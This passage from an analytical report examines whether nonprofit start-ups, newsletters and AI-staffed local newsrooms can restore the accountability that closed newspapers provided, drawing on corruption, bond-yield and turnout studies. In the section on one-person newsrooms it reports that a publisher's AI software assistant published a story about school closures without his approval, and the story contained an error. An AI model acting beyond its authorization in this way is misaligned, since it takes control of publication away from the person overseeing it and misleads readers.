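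The researchers measure this overlap, which they call *congruence*, by multiplying each paper's share of sales in a district by the share of its readers who live there, and adding up the results. Myers (2025), in *Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures*, gives an example from Wisconsin. The leading papers in Milwaukee and Madison each have 81% of their own city's market. But the Milwaukee paper sells across the state, and only 6% of its readers live in the city, whereas 24% of the Madison paper's readers live in Madison. The main papers therefore contribute

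Milwaukee: 0.81 × 0.06 = 0.05

Madison: 0.81 × 0.24 = 0.19.

We would expect a legislator from Madison to get more coverage than one from Milwaukee, even if both are equally interesting.

Snyder and Strömberg found that where newspaper markets overlapped little with congressional districts, voters were less likely to remember their representative's name and less able to describe or rate them. Members of Congress who received less coverage also did less for their districts; for example, they were less likely to testify at congressional hearings. The overlap between districts and television markets had none of these effects, according to *Local newspapers keep politicians accountable* (2010), a summary of the study.

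Myers applied the method to 49 state legislatures from 2000 to 2022, a setting closer to the local politics that closures affect. Using nearly a million articles from 272 newspapers, Myers confirmed that papers write more about legislators who represent more of their readers. Where coverage was stronger, voters knew more about their own state legislator but no more about politics in general, so the extra knowledge probably came from the coverage. More of them also voted in the legislative race instead of stopping after the presidential one. Legislators there sponsored more bills, missed fewer votes and took positions closer to those of the typical voter in their district.

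The studies by Myers and by Snyder and Strömberg support the second premise of the argument for substitution better than most of the closure studies do. Both compare places that all have newspapers but get different amounts of coverage, so the other effects of a closure, such as lost advertising, cannot explain their results. Their method still assumes that the overlap between newspaper markets and districts is unrelated to other political differences between districts. Neither study covers town councils, though Snyder and Strömberg expect a similar loss of accountability in cities and counties.

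Public access to a full record of proceedings may do much less than press coverage. In *Lights, Camera, Inaction?*, Lyons and Ryan (2025) found no systematic effect on state legislatures or their members when the chambers began broadcasting full floor sessions. These broadcasts resemble the meeting videos that AI-staffed outlets transcribe. Few people will watch hours of debate, but a short article drawn from it may reach more people. Cameras may also matter more in a town where no reporter attends the council than in a state capitol that already has a press corps.

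## Whether earlier replacements filled the gap

Since the 2000s, donors have funded nonprofit newsrooms and companies have opened networks of neighborhood websites to replace closed newspapers. Most of these outlets employed human reporters, so their record suggests what cheaper, AI-staffed outlets could realistically achieve.

### The restoration ratio

A new outlet restores an accountability effect if it moves the same outcome back toward where it stood before the newspaper closed. The *restoration ratio* measures how far:

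restoration ratio = −(effect of the new outlet's opening) ÷ (effect of the newspaper's closure)

In the invented counties, losing the daily raised yields by 10 basis points. If yields then fell by 4 basis points after a new outlet opened, the ratio would be −(−4) ÷ 10 = 0.4. A ratio of 1 means full restoration, 0 means none, and a negative ratio means the outlet made things worse.

An outlet with a ratio near 1 is a full substitute for the newspaper, and one with a ratio between 0 and 1 is a partial substitute. The ratio can also depend on who else is reporting locally. A *complement* helps only where other reporters remain. A site that posts meeting transcripts might give a newspaper reporter good leads, but in a news desert nobody would follow them up. A *displacer* crowds out a surviving newspaper and leaves the town with less reporting than before. The additional French papers that Cagé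 studied come closest to being displacers.

Each outcome has its own ratio. An outlet with few readers, some of them bond analysts, might score 0.8 for borrowing costs and 0.1 for turnout. The ratio is meaningless where the closure had no clear effect, as with general obligation bonds, because its denominator may be zero.

For turnout, the ratio of the effect of a newspaper opening to that of a closing is about 1 for American dailies that opened between 1869 and 2004, since Gentzkow and colleagues found no sign that the two effects differed in size. The ratio is much lower in the bond study by Gao and colleagues. Yields fell by about one basis point in the 42 counties that gained a newspaper, a change that was not statistically significant. Closures raised yields by 5.5 basis points for all bonds and 10.6 for revenue bonds, so the ratios are 0.18 and 0.09.

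### Why an opening may not undo a closure

A newspaper loses its readers, sources and reputation soon after it closes, but a new outlet needs years to build its own. A clerk who would have mentioned a suspicious contract to a reporter she had known for a decade is unlikely to call a stranger. Until recently, many start-ups closed before people got to know them. Tim Franklin of Medill told Poynter in 2025 that about as many start-ups used to close each year as opened, and that their number had begun to grow only in the past couple of years.

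Even an outlet that changed officials' behavior at once might not affect prosecution statistics for some time. Matherly and Greenwood collected the dates in the charging documents for 1,383 federal corruption cases. On average, prosecutors filed charges about nine years after the earliest date and 1.75 years after the latest. The earliest date may sometimes be the founding of a company rather than the start of a fraud, so nine years probably overstates the delay. But even if the true delay is four or five years and a nonprofit that opened in 2014 deterred every new scheme in its area, prosecutors would still have been charging mostly older schemes in 2018, when the study's data end.

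### Internet use and borrowing costs

If lenders and residents could get the same information online, a newspaper closure should matter less where more people use the internet. Gao and colleagues tested this by comparing states with high and low internet use, and found no significant difference in how closures affected yields. They concluded that online sources were not a perfect substitute for newspapers, at least between 1999 and 2015.

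This test is blunt because two estimates can be some way apart without the difference being statistically significant, and because a state's internet use measures how many people are online, not whether anyone publishes local news there. Gao and colleagues describe the online outlets of the time as mostly passing on news rather than producing it. They cite a 2011 Pew survey in which Americans relied on newspapers at least as much as on any other source for 11 of 16 local topics, including taxes, zoning and local government. The internet led on five. The result is therefore stronger evidence against sites that rewrite other people's stories than against an outlet that covers meetings itself.

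Other newspapers may have been better substitutes, since yields did not rise after closures in the few counties that started with four or more dailies.

### Nonprofits and Patch in the corruption study

Matherly and Greenwood added variables for the opening of other sites in each court district to the regression that had linked newspaper closures to more federal corruption cases. These sites included nonprofit newsrooms that belong to the Institute for Nonprofit News, an industry group; digital outlets from Project News Oasis, a list that the researchers treated as high quality; Patch, a network of neighborhood sites; and "pink slime" sites, which look like local newspapers but carry partisan content and repackaged press releases.

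The table gives their estimates for the number of cases, with 95% margins of error calculated from the standard errors, and the restoration ratio each estimate implies.

| Event | Change in cases | Restoration ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Major daily closes | +7.6% ± 5.1 | |
| Nonprofit newsroom opens | −4.0% ± 7.8 | 0.52 |
| Pink slime site opens | −3.7% ± 8.9 | 0.48 |
| Project News Oasis outlet opens | −1.7% ± 4.2 | 0.23 |
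| Patch site opens | +1.6% ± 4.3 | −0.21 |

The ratio for nonprofits comes from dividing the two coefficients:

0.0398 ÷ 0.0762 = 0.52.

At face value, a nonprofit newsroom undid about half the effect of losing a major daily. But the estimate is compatible with anything from an 11.8% fall in cases to a 3.8% rise, so the fraction undone could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 1.5. That range treats the effect of a closure as known exactly. If we allow for uncertainty in both estimates and assume their errors are unrelated, it widens to roughly −0.6 to 2.5.

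The pink slime sites do almost no local reporting, yet their ratio is nearly the same as the nonprofits'. Either press releases restrain officials about as well as investigative reporters do, or the estimates are too imprecise to show a difference.

According to Greenwood's article for Columbia Journalism Review, online outlets had no meaningful impact on corruption rates. The evidence on nonprofits is too weak to support that claim. The standard error is so large that even if opening a nonprofit had completely reversed the effect of a closure, the test would have had only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant result. The evidence on Patch is firmer because the margin of error is smaller, and even the most favorable end of the range implies that Patch reversed only about a third of a closure's effect.

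Some of the imprecision comes from the size of the court districts. If a nonprofit covers a city with a tenth of its district's population and cuts corruption there by a fifth, cases in the whole district would fall by 2%, far too little for this study to detect.

The regression also does not directly test whether nonprofits fill the gap left by a closed daily, because it estimates what happened when a nonprofit opened in any district, whether or not that district had lost a daily. A direct test would compare the rise in cases after closures in districts with and without a nonprofit. Matherly and Greenwood instead point out that the estimated effect of a closure persisted when they added the new variables. It moved only from 7.3% to 7.6%, but it would also have stayed about the same if nonprofits did reduce corruption and had opened as often in districts that kept their newspapers as in those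 that lost them.

It is unclear whether a rise or a fall in prosecutions counts as success. Usher and Kim-Leffingwell welcomed the rise in prosecutions after nonprofits opened, but on Matherly and Greenwood's reading that rise would give a negative restoration ratio. A newsroom might well expose old schemes in its early years and deter new ones later, and the two effects could average close to zero.

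Some nonprofits can expose wrongdoing. The Journalist's Resource gives the example of Mississippi Today, whose reporter Anna Wolfe won a Pulitzer Prize for uncovering a $77 million welfare scandal. But even Usher, who thinks nonprofits work, describes their role as "supplemental" in a passage that the American Journalism Project quotes.

### Who reads the nonprofits

An outlet can replace a closed newspaper for voters only if people who lost the newspaper start reading the outlet. For *Assessing the impact of non-profit local news*, Hayes (2025) surveyed 650 adults in New Hampshire, 2,020 in Michigan and 655 in Montana between April and June 2024. Each state has a large statewide nonprofit newsroom. The last row of the table is the share of respondents who regularly use the nonprofit, multiplied by the share of those users who named no other local source.

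| | New Hampshire | Michigan | Montana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet | New Hampshire Public Radio | Bridge Michigan | Montana Free Press |
| Founded | 1981 | 2011 | 2016 |
| Regular users | 35% | 18% | 24% |
| Users who also use another local source | 93% | 98% | 97% |
| Adults who use only the nonprofit | 2.5% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Nearly everyone who used the nonprofits was already getting local news elsewhere. In the American and Italian studies of turnout, every hundred new readers of local news added about four voters. If people who use only the nonprofit would otherwise have followed no local news, and their turnout rises at the same rate, the nonprofits would add about ten votes per 10,000 adults in New Hampshire and one or two in Michigan.

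The oldest outlet has the largest audience, which is expected if reputation takes time to build, but it also has a radio signal. Age can't be the whole explanation, because Montana Free Press is five years younger than Bridge Michigan yet reaches a larger share of its state's population. Each of the three newsrooms has 13 to 17 full-time editorial staff, and Michigan has roughly nine times as many people as Montana. A newsroom of that size may reach a larger share of people in a less populous state.

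In all three states, the best predictor of using the nonprofit was how closely someone already followed the news. Hayes also found that users viewed the nonprofits at least as favorably as other outlets, and that they were better informed about their state and more engaged in their communities. That last finding is encouraging, but a one-time survey can't separate the effect of the reporting from the habits of the people who choose to read it.

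Usher argues that a nonprofit with a fraction of a newspaper's former reach can still influence the local news agenda if television stations and newspapers carry its work often enough. This is least likely to happen in the places that most need reporting. Closures in 2026 left five counties across a 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois with essentially no local journalism, according to the Local News Initiative. A nonprofit called Southern Illinois Source opened there in October with a $100,000 grant, and it aims to hire students and freelancers and share their stories with outlets across the state. Editors in Chicago may well publish the stories, but the five counties have almost no local outlets left to carry them.

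Other programs add reporters to existing newsrooms. Report for America places journalists with local outlets in the United States, and the BBC's Local Democracy Reporting Service pays British news organizations to employ reporters who cover councils. Metzger found that outlets such as the Daily Memphian and Montana Free Press valued their Report for America positions. Erik Peterson's study of 70 American newspapers, summarized by The Journalist's Resource, found that losing 12 reporters was associated with about 500 fewer political stories a year, or 42 per reporter. If hiring has the opposite effect, each new reporter adds roughly 40 political stories a year. These programs are designed to complement existing newsrooms, so they can't place reporters in news deserts, which have no newsroom to employ them.

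### Where start-ups open

The Local News Initiative reports that Medill's researchers identified 287 local news start-ups between 2022 and 2026. Those that opened in the past year replaced fewer than half of the newspapers that closed. Many start-ups are also small. The Local News Initiative's *The State of Local News 2022* (2022) found that most digital-only sites employed six or fewer full-time reporters. At Peterson's rate, six reporters would produce about 250 political stories a year.

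Start-ups also tend to open where other news is available. In 2025 Metzger counted 695 stand-alone digital sites and 853 network sites. Almost 500 counties had at least one, but only a quarter of those counties were rural. Axios' *Most U.S. counties have little to no local news sources* (2024) reports that none of the 740 network sites in the 2024 count covered a county that had been a news desert. The evidence on digital replacements therefore comes mostly from places that still had other news outlets, and little is known about how a start-up performs as the only newsroom in a rural county.

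The number of sites can be misleading, too, because a network can expand quickly without hiring many reporters. Patch had more than 11,000 sites in 2025, up from just under 2,000 a year earlier, but Metzger found original local reporting on only 535 of them. Almost all the rest were newsletters that collected news from elsewhere.

Much of this geographic pattern comes from funding. Nearly half of the new digital outlets are nonprofits that depend on donors, according to Axios (2025), and donors are concentrated in cities. Metzger examined the 10,000 largest journalism grants of the previous five years, worth more than $1.1 billion, and found that 98% of the money went to organizations in urban areas. The remaining 2% is about $22 million, or $4.4 million a year, which would pay about 73 reporters across the rural United States at a salary of $60,000.

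The largest recent effort, Press Forward, spreads its grants more widely. It is a coalition of 144 funders that has invested nearly $600 million in local news since 2023, according to its report *Changing How America Funds Local News* (2026). More than a quarter of the grants from its shared fund had gone to rural communities by 2025. In Kentucky, its chapter works with Report for America to train residents as journalists, which could help in places that have no newsroom to host a reporter. The coalition has invested an average of about $200 million a year, less than a quarter of what Rebuild Local News wants. Its published results cover money and newsroom capacity, not whether officials behave differently in the places it funds.

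Digital publishers as a whole were not absorbing the reporters newspapers let go. Between 2023 and 2024, newspapers cut more than 1,200 journalists' jobs and digital publishers cut more than 1,800, though the digital figure includes national companies.

An AI-staffed outlet might be cheap enough to open in counties that donors overlook, but it could have trouble reaching people there. On average, fewer than half the residents of a news desert can get the fastest internet connections, and in a fifth of these counties fewer than one in ten can. Public broadcasters' signals reach 82% of news deserts, and many Brazilian voters learned of the auditors' findings by radio. But a station can reach a county without having a reporter at its council meetings, and in July 2025 Congress withdrew the stations' federal funding.

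## How AI-staffed local newsrooms work

AI-staffed outlets that do original reporting usually work from recordings of public meetings. Many councils post these recordings online, so nobody from the outlet has to attend. Software turns each recording into a news story in several steps, and facts can be lost at each one.

Tucson Daily Brief, a site that Nicholas De Leon runs in his spare time, covered the Tucson council's September 9, 2026 meeting both before and after it took place. Its preview led with a proposal to rename a park after a local civil rights activist.

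### Recording and transcription

By 2022, more than 2,800 American local governments had put meeting videos on YouTube, according to a count cited in *PUBLICSPEAK* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a study of software that finds residents' comments in council recordings. The country has about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships. Some of the others post recordings elsewhere, but the software can't transcribe a meeting that has no recording.

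Even a full recording of a public meeting leaves out closed sessions, which state laws generally allow for lawsuits, land purchases and personnel matters. It also leaves out whatever officials settled beforehand. In Bell, the council never approved the police chief's contract, so no recording could have revealed it.

A newsroom that covered only regular council sessions would miss votes taken in study sessions, such as the Tucson council's December 1 rejection of a contract for photo radar cameras (De Leon 2026, *Tucson council rejects photo radar contract 6-1*). VoicesView, a research tool described in *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues 2026), covers only regular sessions, but this suits its purpose, which is to collect residents' comments.

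Xu and colleagues transcribe recordings in a fairly standard way. One model finds the parts that contain speech, and the system cuts them into clips of about 30 seconds. A second model writes out the words in each clip. A third compares the voices and gives each speaker a number.

AI tools are prone to getting names wrong. De Leon has said that transcription software can mangle Spanish-language names, according to The Sam Ellis Show, and a newsletter in Maine turned Megunticook Lake into "Megunticock Lake". Such errors are embarrassing in a summary, but they do more damage to accountability reporting. If a transcript misspells a contractor's name, a reporter who searches for the correct spelling won't find the meeting where the council discussed the contract.

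### Speakers and agenda items

At this stage a transcript may show that speaker 4 proposed a motion, but not who speaker 4 is. Xu and colleagues first separate officials from residents by how they usually speak at public meetings. Officials tend to speak often and briefly, while residents speak rarely and at length and usually introduce themselves. The system turns each of these habits into a rule and learns from labeled meetings how much weight to give it. It is therefore unlikely to label someone who speaks five times as a resident, but it can. The system also uses two language models, one that looks for where each section of the meeting begins and one that classifies each remark by its wording. Further rules correct the models when they disagree.

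The researchers tested the system on 30,000 remarks from council meetings in seven cities, including Seattle and Jackson, Michigan. It identified residents' comments 10% better on average than the best earlier methods, and up to 40% better in some cities.

Identifying the officials is a separate problem. City Bureau, a nonprofit newsroom in Chicago, trains and pays residents, called Documenters, to take notes at public meetings. In City Bureau's *Many Organizations Are Using AI Coverage* (2026), one Documenter complained that board members often don't state their names or have name cards visible to remote viewers. The Tucson council decided the park question by 4 votes to 3, and a story that swapped two members' votes would mislead voters about who was responsible.

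The software must also divide the transcript by agenda item. In their review of the methods, *NLP for Local Governance Meeting Records*, Campos, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that items can be nested. A budget debate, for example, can contain departmental allocations, proposed amendments and a discussion of the final vote. Councils also return to a motion later in the meeting. Xu and colleagues found that cities announce the start of public comments in different words and often don't announce the end. Dividing the transcript incorrectly can attach a resident's objection to the wrong project or miss an amendment.

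In September, Tucson's council imposed a moratorium on naming and renaming city assets instead of voting on the renaming item as the agenda described it, according to *Tucson council freezes all park namings rather than vote on Baldenegro proposal* (De Leon, 2026). Software that took its headings from the agenda would have looked for a renaming decision that the council never made.

### Summarizing

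A summary has to distinguish what a council discussed from what it decided. In November 2024 Civic Sunlight, a Maine start-up, told subscribers that the council in Concord, New Hampshire, had approved money for a sports field and a library activity center. The council had only discussed the field, and the activity center had received its funding years earlier, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Rise of AI Local News* (2025).

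Tom Cochran, one of Civic Sunlight's founders, put its accuracy at about 90% to 95%. Suppose this means that each statement has a 95% chance of being right, and that errors are independent. A report with 20 statements would then be free of errors only

0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time.

At 99% accuracy the figure would be 82%. Cochran made that estimate in May 2025, and models have improved a lot since then, but one wrong statement about a vote can still ruin a story.

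Campos and colleagues found that general-purpose models often fail to capture council procedure, while models trained on meeting records write more coherent and informative summaries that focus more on decisions. They also found few records suitable for this training, because researchers have hand-labeled only a small number of council transcripts.

VoicesView makes errors easier to catch by linking each statement in its summaries to the comment behind it and to the moment in the video when the resident made it. Finding the right comments was harder. When someone searched for a short term such as "housing", only 49% of the comments retrieved were relevant. Yan and colleagues then had a language model write an imaginary comment on the topic, and the tool searched for real comments that resembled it. This raised the share to 84%. Because some comments were still irrelevant, a summary could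 accurately reflect what the tool retrieved and still mislead readers about what residents had said about housing.

### Choosing what is news

Most council business is routine, so an outlet has to choose which items to cover. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (Hagar, Silver and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could pick out story leads. Three of the researchers identified 75 possible leads in 20 articles about how newsrooms use AI. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 72 of them and raised seven false alarms. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, found 60 and raised 24 false alarms.

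The models also rated each lead's newsworthiness from 1 to 5. One model came within a point of the lead's average human rating 92% of the time, but a score of 3 for every lead would also be within a point of any average between 2 and 4. All five models had a negative R², meaning their squared errors were larger than if they had given every lead the overall average human rating. But the three human raters agreed with one another only slightly, so the right ratings were unclear.

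The researchers then ran the system on live articles for a week. It extracted 274 leads, and a reporter who covers the subject checked 20 of them. The reporter agreed with only half of the software's high ratings, and the software failed to rate highly half of the leads the reporter did. Still, three of the 20 were important and new to the reporter. The software tended to overrate vague but novel ideas and underrate projects with real effects. Each daily run cost about 15 cents.

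Council meetings may be harder to cover, because someone had already decided that each of these articles was worth writing. Campos and colleagues mention a dataset that links items on the San Francisco council's agenda to press coverage, which would be a closer test of that task. But a model trained on that data would learn to choose the kinds of stories that newspapers already considered news.

Before the September meeting, De Leon's *Tucson Mayor & Council — What to Watch* (2026) ranked the park renaming first and the naming of a softball complex second, above an agreement to provide emergency legal help for tenants facing eviction. The meeting also included permission to acquire land for a street safety project. A reporter looking for misconduct might have started with that item, since a land deal can enrich an official's friends.

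The preview was right that the renaming would be important, but it predicted a debate over whose legacy the city should honor. The next day's brief reported that the council had paused the renaming after members learned of misconduct allegations. It credited a local television station for that information, which would not have been in any agenda.

### Checking and publishing

De Leon says his software's drafts on town meetings are about 90% ready to publish, according to *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a summary of Kahn's article that an AI drafted and human editors revised. He checks each draft against the transcript, which should catch anything the drafting model made up, but he would also have to listen to the recording to catch errors in the transcript.

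Other outlets leave more of the checking to software. Moj Kraj, a Croatian site, covers more than 124 localities and draws on over 2,000 sources. Its software scores each draft on qualities such as neutrality, and only 20 to 30 of about 100 drafts a day score high enough to publish.

Automated checks can pass a false claim. In November, Moj Kraj's software found a source that gave Friday as the day a film educator died but missed another that gave Saturday. The publisher corrected the obituary after the Croatian Film Association got in touch. The same could happen with a contract price if a press release and the signed contract gave different figures.

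### Newsletters that gather other outlets' reporting

Most of the AI outlets with the largest audiences do no reporting. Patch, the network of neighborhood sites, starts producing an AI newsletter for a town as soon as one person there signs up. By March 2026 it had done so in 14,000 communities, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Hyperlocal AI with a Million Subscribers* (2026). The newsletters had nearly a million subscribers, or about 70 per community.

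The software selects five stories from publishers Patch has approved and writes short summaries with links to the originals. It adds events, weather and social media posts from accounts such as those of police departments, according to Axios' *Patch scales to 30,000 U.S. communities with AI newsletters*. Patch had to build a list matching each town to its publishers because AI models confused towns with the same name. Patch's chief executive, Warren St. John, says readers still complain a few times a week about news from "the wrong Springfield".

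Patch's newsletters avoid divisive subjects such as local politics. One for Frederick, Maryland, opened with a public meeting of a domestic violence panel and included nothing from the city's newspaper, which publishes six days a week. St. John said the omission was not deliberate.

6AM City produces similar newsletters in more than 400 American markets. It uses AI to start daily newsletters in towns as small as 20,000 people for "pennies a day", and its co-founder hopes to add community editors later (Owens, *How a local newsletter company is leveraging AI*, 2025). The Jersey Bee, in New Jersey, has the equivalent of one and a half staff and uses its own AI tool. In a year it produced nearly 5,000 short items and more than 2,200 newsletters, or about six a day (The Fix, *How The Jersey Bee uses AI to deliver local news more effectively*, 2025).

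Newsletters of this kind publish almost nothing new about officials, so they do little for the first two steps of the exposure chain, reach and noticing. They can help with the last step. If a newspaper exposes a corrupt mayor, a newsletter that links to the story may bring it to voters who don't read the paper. Readers may also be more likely to believe the story, since they can see who reported it. None of this works in a news desert, where there is no local story to link to.

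These newsletters may be more valuable as a way to fund reporting. St. John told Axios in 2025 that they had noticeably raised Patch's revenue, and that the company had hired a breaking news reporter for Georgia after the newsletters did well there. But Patch employed only 85 full-time newsroom staff at the time, far fewer than one for every hundred communities its newsletters now reach.

### Meeting summarizers

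Civic Sunlight sends residents a free newsletter about their own council, with links to the relevant moments in the meeting video. In May 2025 it covered about twenty towns in Maine and nearby states and had more than a thousand subscribers, or roughly 50 per town. Hamlet, a California company, makes summaries for the cities of Palo Alto and Saratoga, and citymeetings.nyc covers public proceedings in New York.

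Such services publish facts that no newspaper has reported, at least where no reporter watches the meetings. The facts were already public, but hardly anyone would have sat through three hours of video to find them. The services therefore strengthen noticing, but they add little to reach because they summarize only what people said on the recording. Their audiences are also too small to do much for the last link. At the rate in the American turnout studies, 50 new readers would add two votes.

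Residents seem to benefit from this kind of tool. Yan and colleagues had 72 people in Ann Arbor and Seattle use VoicesView to read what others had said at council meetings. The share who correctly answered a question about council procedure rose from 53% to 74%. The share who felt that local government heard them rose from 28% to 46%, an increase of about 13 people. But neither council had done anything differently, so participants felt better heard without gaining any influence.

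Summaries may be more useful to reporters. Since autumn 2024, reporters at the *Midcoast Villager*, a Maine weekly, have had access to Civic Sunlight's whole database, including summaries for towns that the public service doesn't cover, such as the small island of North Haven. Alex Seitz-Wald, an editor there, said the paper had never had enough staff to cover all those towns. Now its reporters can read a summary and decide whether to look further.

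### The Daily News franchise

Paul Allen's company Citizen Portal has collected transcripts of public meetings and government documents since 2023. In October 2026 he launched Daily News, which lets anyone start a local publication and fill it with AI-written articles based on that material. By early December, 34 of its 45 titles had a human editor, according to Columbia Journalism Review, though some of these editors worked for Citizen Portal or another of Allen's ventures. Another 210 people had applied to edit a paper in their hometown.

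The human editors decide how much work they do. Omar Billawala, a part-time contracts attorney, edits the papers for San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland. He spends four to six hours a day talking to the company's AI agents, an average of 80 minutes to two hours per city. A recent San Jose front page included the weather, a pet adoption notice and an article about a local soccer player.

Each editor pays at least $299 a month, and more in larger places. Once subscriptions have covered the fee, the company takes half of any further revenue. An editor with monthly revenue R therefore keeps

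(R − $299) ÷ 2.

To earn $5,000 a month, about a reporter's salary, an editor needs $10,299 in monthly revenue, which would take about 2,060 subscribers paying $5 a month. Allen says people are signing up to run papers in towns with a few hundred residents. A paper there could not support a full-time editor, though it might cover its fee if the editor worked for free.

Like other meeting summaries, the franchise's articles mainly strengthen noticing, and some probably contain facts that nobody else has published. They do less to strengthen belief. The site credits each article to a "desk" instead of giving it a byline. The company's AI scores every article on newsworthiness, sources and political leaning, but only after publication. Yan and colleagues cite a survey across 28 markets in which 19% of people were comfortable with news made mostly by AI under human oversight, compared with 36%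 for news made mostly by humans with AI's help.

### Newsrooms with one person or none

Kahn reports that Jindex.ai, a database of AI projects in journalism, lists about 30 AI-native newsrooms worldwide. They differ mainly in what a person does before publication. At *Journal Métro* in Montreal, the editor-in-chief is the only human employee and checks every AI draft. At Redazione Zero, an Italian general news site, software selects, writes and checks the stories, and the publisher, Emilio Salmeri, deals with complaints afterward. Salmeri has banned crime and court reporting to limit the harm from mistakes. The ban may well be prudent, but the same rule would keep a local outlet from covering its mayor's trial.

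Tucson Daily Brief comes closest to a small newspaper. De Leon publishes meeting reports he has edited himself, along with a morning roundup that nobody reads before it goes out. The roundup collects stories from outlets including KGUN 9, a Tucson television station. TWiT, a technology podcast network, claims that most of what the site covers would otherwise go unreported, which seems exaggerated. In a sample of nine government items, the first three from each of three briefs published in September, October and December 2026, only two credit only the site's own meeting reports.

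Both stories are the kind a newspaper would have covered. In October, the Tucson council required reporting on how the police use license plate readers (De Leon, 2026, *Tucson council renews police vehicle-theft task force, adds license plate reader reporting*). In December, the council in neighboring Marana split 3–3 on a deal that would let a landowner build a data center without rezoning. The brief gave the date of the next meeting, when the council would take up the question again, so residents had almost two weeks to object. The California journalists said shrinking newsrooms had stopped giving this kind of warning.

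The site strengthens noticing, and De Leon's phone calls for some stories slightly extend reach. He also labels council reports with the AI model that drafted them and the person who edited them, which may help with belief. But the site depends on one person's spare time and is not yet profitable.

This kind of oversight can easily fail. The software assistant that De Leon uses to build the site once published a feature on proposed school closures without his specific approval. The story included a school that the district had already taken off its list. De Leon removed the story and later put a corrected version at the same address without a note about the earlier one, so a parent who read the first version might never have learned that it was wrong. He now requires the assistant to get his explicit approval before it changes anything readers can see.

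### Tools inside staffed newsrooms

CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California's state government, runs a database called Digital Democracy. According to CalMatters (2024), it contains every word spoken in public hearings, every bill and vote, and every donation to a politician. AI searches these records for anything unusual and sends reporters "tip sheets" with story ideas. The tips can flag odd voting patterns or possible conflicts of interest, according to the National Press Foundation's *How CalMatters Uses AI to Keep Officials Accountable in State Politics*.

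CalMatters lets the public search the records but does not publish the tips. In JournalismAI's *CalMatters*, Neil Chase of CalMatters compared the tips to a reporter's notebook: "They are notes. They are not facts." Reporters discuss a tip with their editors and then investigate it.

CBS News California and CalMatters have used the database in several published investigations, including one about a bill to restrict sales of anti-aging skincare to minors, which died without a vote, according to Watts in *Digital Democracy*. CBS says only that the reporting used the database, so a tip sheet may not have prompted it. Still, the database suits this kind of story because reporters can search thousands of bills for those that died without a vote. Legislators can let a bill die this way without going on record against it, so a reporter must then find out who stopped it and why.

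Digital Democracy has since launched in Hawaii, according to the newsletter Local News Industry Pulse. In April 2026, Digital Democracy received $9 million from the entrepreneur Reid Hoffman and Lever for Change, which runs philanthropic competitions, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Nonprofit newsroom covering California with an AI/data tool to explore state government*. That would pay 150 reporters $60,000 each for a year. But Digital Democracy covers state legislatures, and town councils seldom keep such complete records.

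City Bureau uses AI to prepare its Documenters, who attend meetings in person. They work in more than 20 cities and have built up over 15,000 sets of observations. In October 2026 the group introduced the Contextualizer Brief, a short memo for Documenters to read before a meeting. It covers the public body's background, its regular speakers, recent topics and any jargon. AI drafts the memo from past Documenters' notes, and editors who know the subject revise it. City Bureau spent ten months designing it with Documenters and staff in Chicago, Detroit and Cleveland.

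A first-time Documenter who knows the names and the history is more likely to notice that a contract has returned to the council at a higher price. People in the room can also talk to residents and officials afterward, which extends their reach beyond that of a summary.

Tools like these help with noticing and keep the newsroom's existing strength on the other links. In the invented example of the exposure chain, a newspaper had a 0.4 chance of noticing wrongdoing within its reach, and the overall chance of exposure was 0.08. If a tool raised the first figure to 0.6, the overall chance would become

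0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12.

That is 50% more than before, and about four times the 0.029 for the outlet that read every record but that few people believed.

### What meeting coverage costs

Software is now a small part of the cost of covering meetings, far less than people. The Daily News minimum fee is $3,588 a year, and daily runs of Hagar and colleagues' search system would cost about $55.

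The 54 Ann Arbor council meetings in Yan and colleagues' data lasted an average of 2.3 hours. At that length, if a town had four public bodies that each met twice a month, a reporter would need about 220 hours a year to sit through all 96 meetings, or 11% of a 2,000-hour working year. That would cost $6,600 at $30 an hour. If AI drafted the reports and an editor spent an hour checking each one, the cost would fall to $2,900 plus software.

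The saving would also include some writing time, but it is small compared with the $60,000 salary of a reporter, who spends most of the year on other work. The saving grows with the number of towns. A newsroom covering ten such towns would need more than one full-time reporter just to watch the meetings, which is why these tools suit the *Midcoast Villager* well.

### Searching records and requesting them

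Besides summarizing meetings, current AI agents can search property records and campaign donations, draft a request under a state's open-records law, track the deadline, and compare each line of a new budget with last year's. This would help the outlet find some of the wrongdoing that nobody mentions in a meeting.

Suppose a city reports paying its manager and three deputies a total of $600,000, but its budget sets aside $1.4 million for the same four salaries. An agent comparing these figures for every city in a county each year would find the $800,000 gap, and a reporter could ask about it. A check like this might have caught Rizzo in Bell.

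Local outlets that use agents in this way are hard to find. Digital Democracy does something similar for state politics by looking for connections between votes and donations. RuntimeWire, a one-person American technology site, has used agents to check a story against records. Kahn reports that its founder, Ryan Merket, noticed an important disclosure in the live transcript of a security conference. The agents compared it with official materials and records of earlier incidents. The site published the story about six minutes after he gave them the transcript, three hours before *Wired*. But the company involved had disclosed the information itself, on stage, and Merket decided that it was news.

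Tucson Daily Brief also publishes some public records, such as county food permits. It produces these listings without an AI model and notes that a permit doesn't mean a restaurant has opened. The same approach could work for contracts or land sales, which are more relevant to accountability.

Traditional newsrooms also make limited use of AI. For *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can*, Cifliku and Heuer (2026) interviewed 21 local journalists in Germany. The journalists used AI mainly to help with writing and rarely to analyze data. They were willing to use it to process data and find stories, but knew little about what it could do.

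At The Raytrace, his video game news site, De Leon let software decide when to email companies for comment. It sent two requests about the same story to a game company's merchandise help desk, and a third about a story he had already dropped. The software now checks that the address is for the press and that no earlier request to the company is still open. If the checks are inconclusive, it leaves the email as a draft.

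A records request needs the same checks, and often a person as well. Software can remind a city that its reply is late, but if the city refuses to hand over a contract, the outlet needs someone willing to appeal or go to court.

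## How AI-staffed newsrooms fail as watchdogs

AI-staffed outlets can fail at every step of exposing wrongdoing, but most of the documented failures concern whether readers can believe what the outlets publish. Anyone can check a false story after publication, but a story that an outlet missed stays unknown unless somebody else finds it. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to which failures are most common.

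### What officials choose to record

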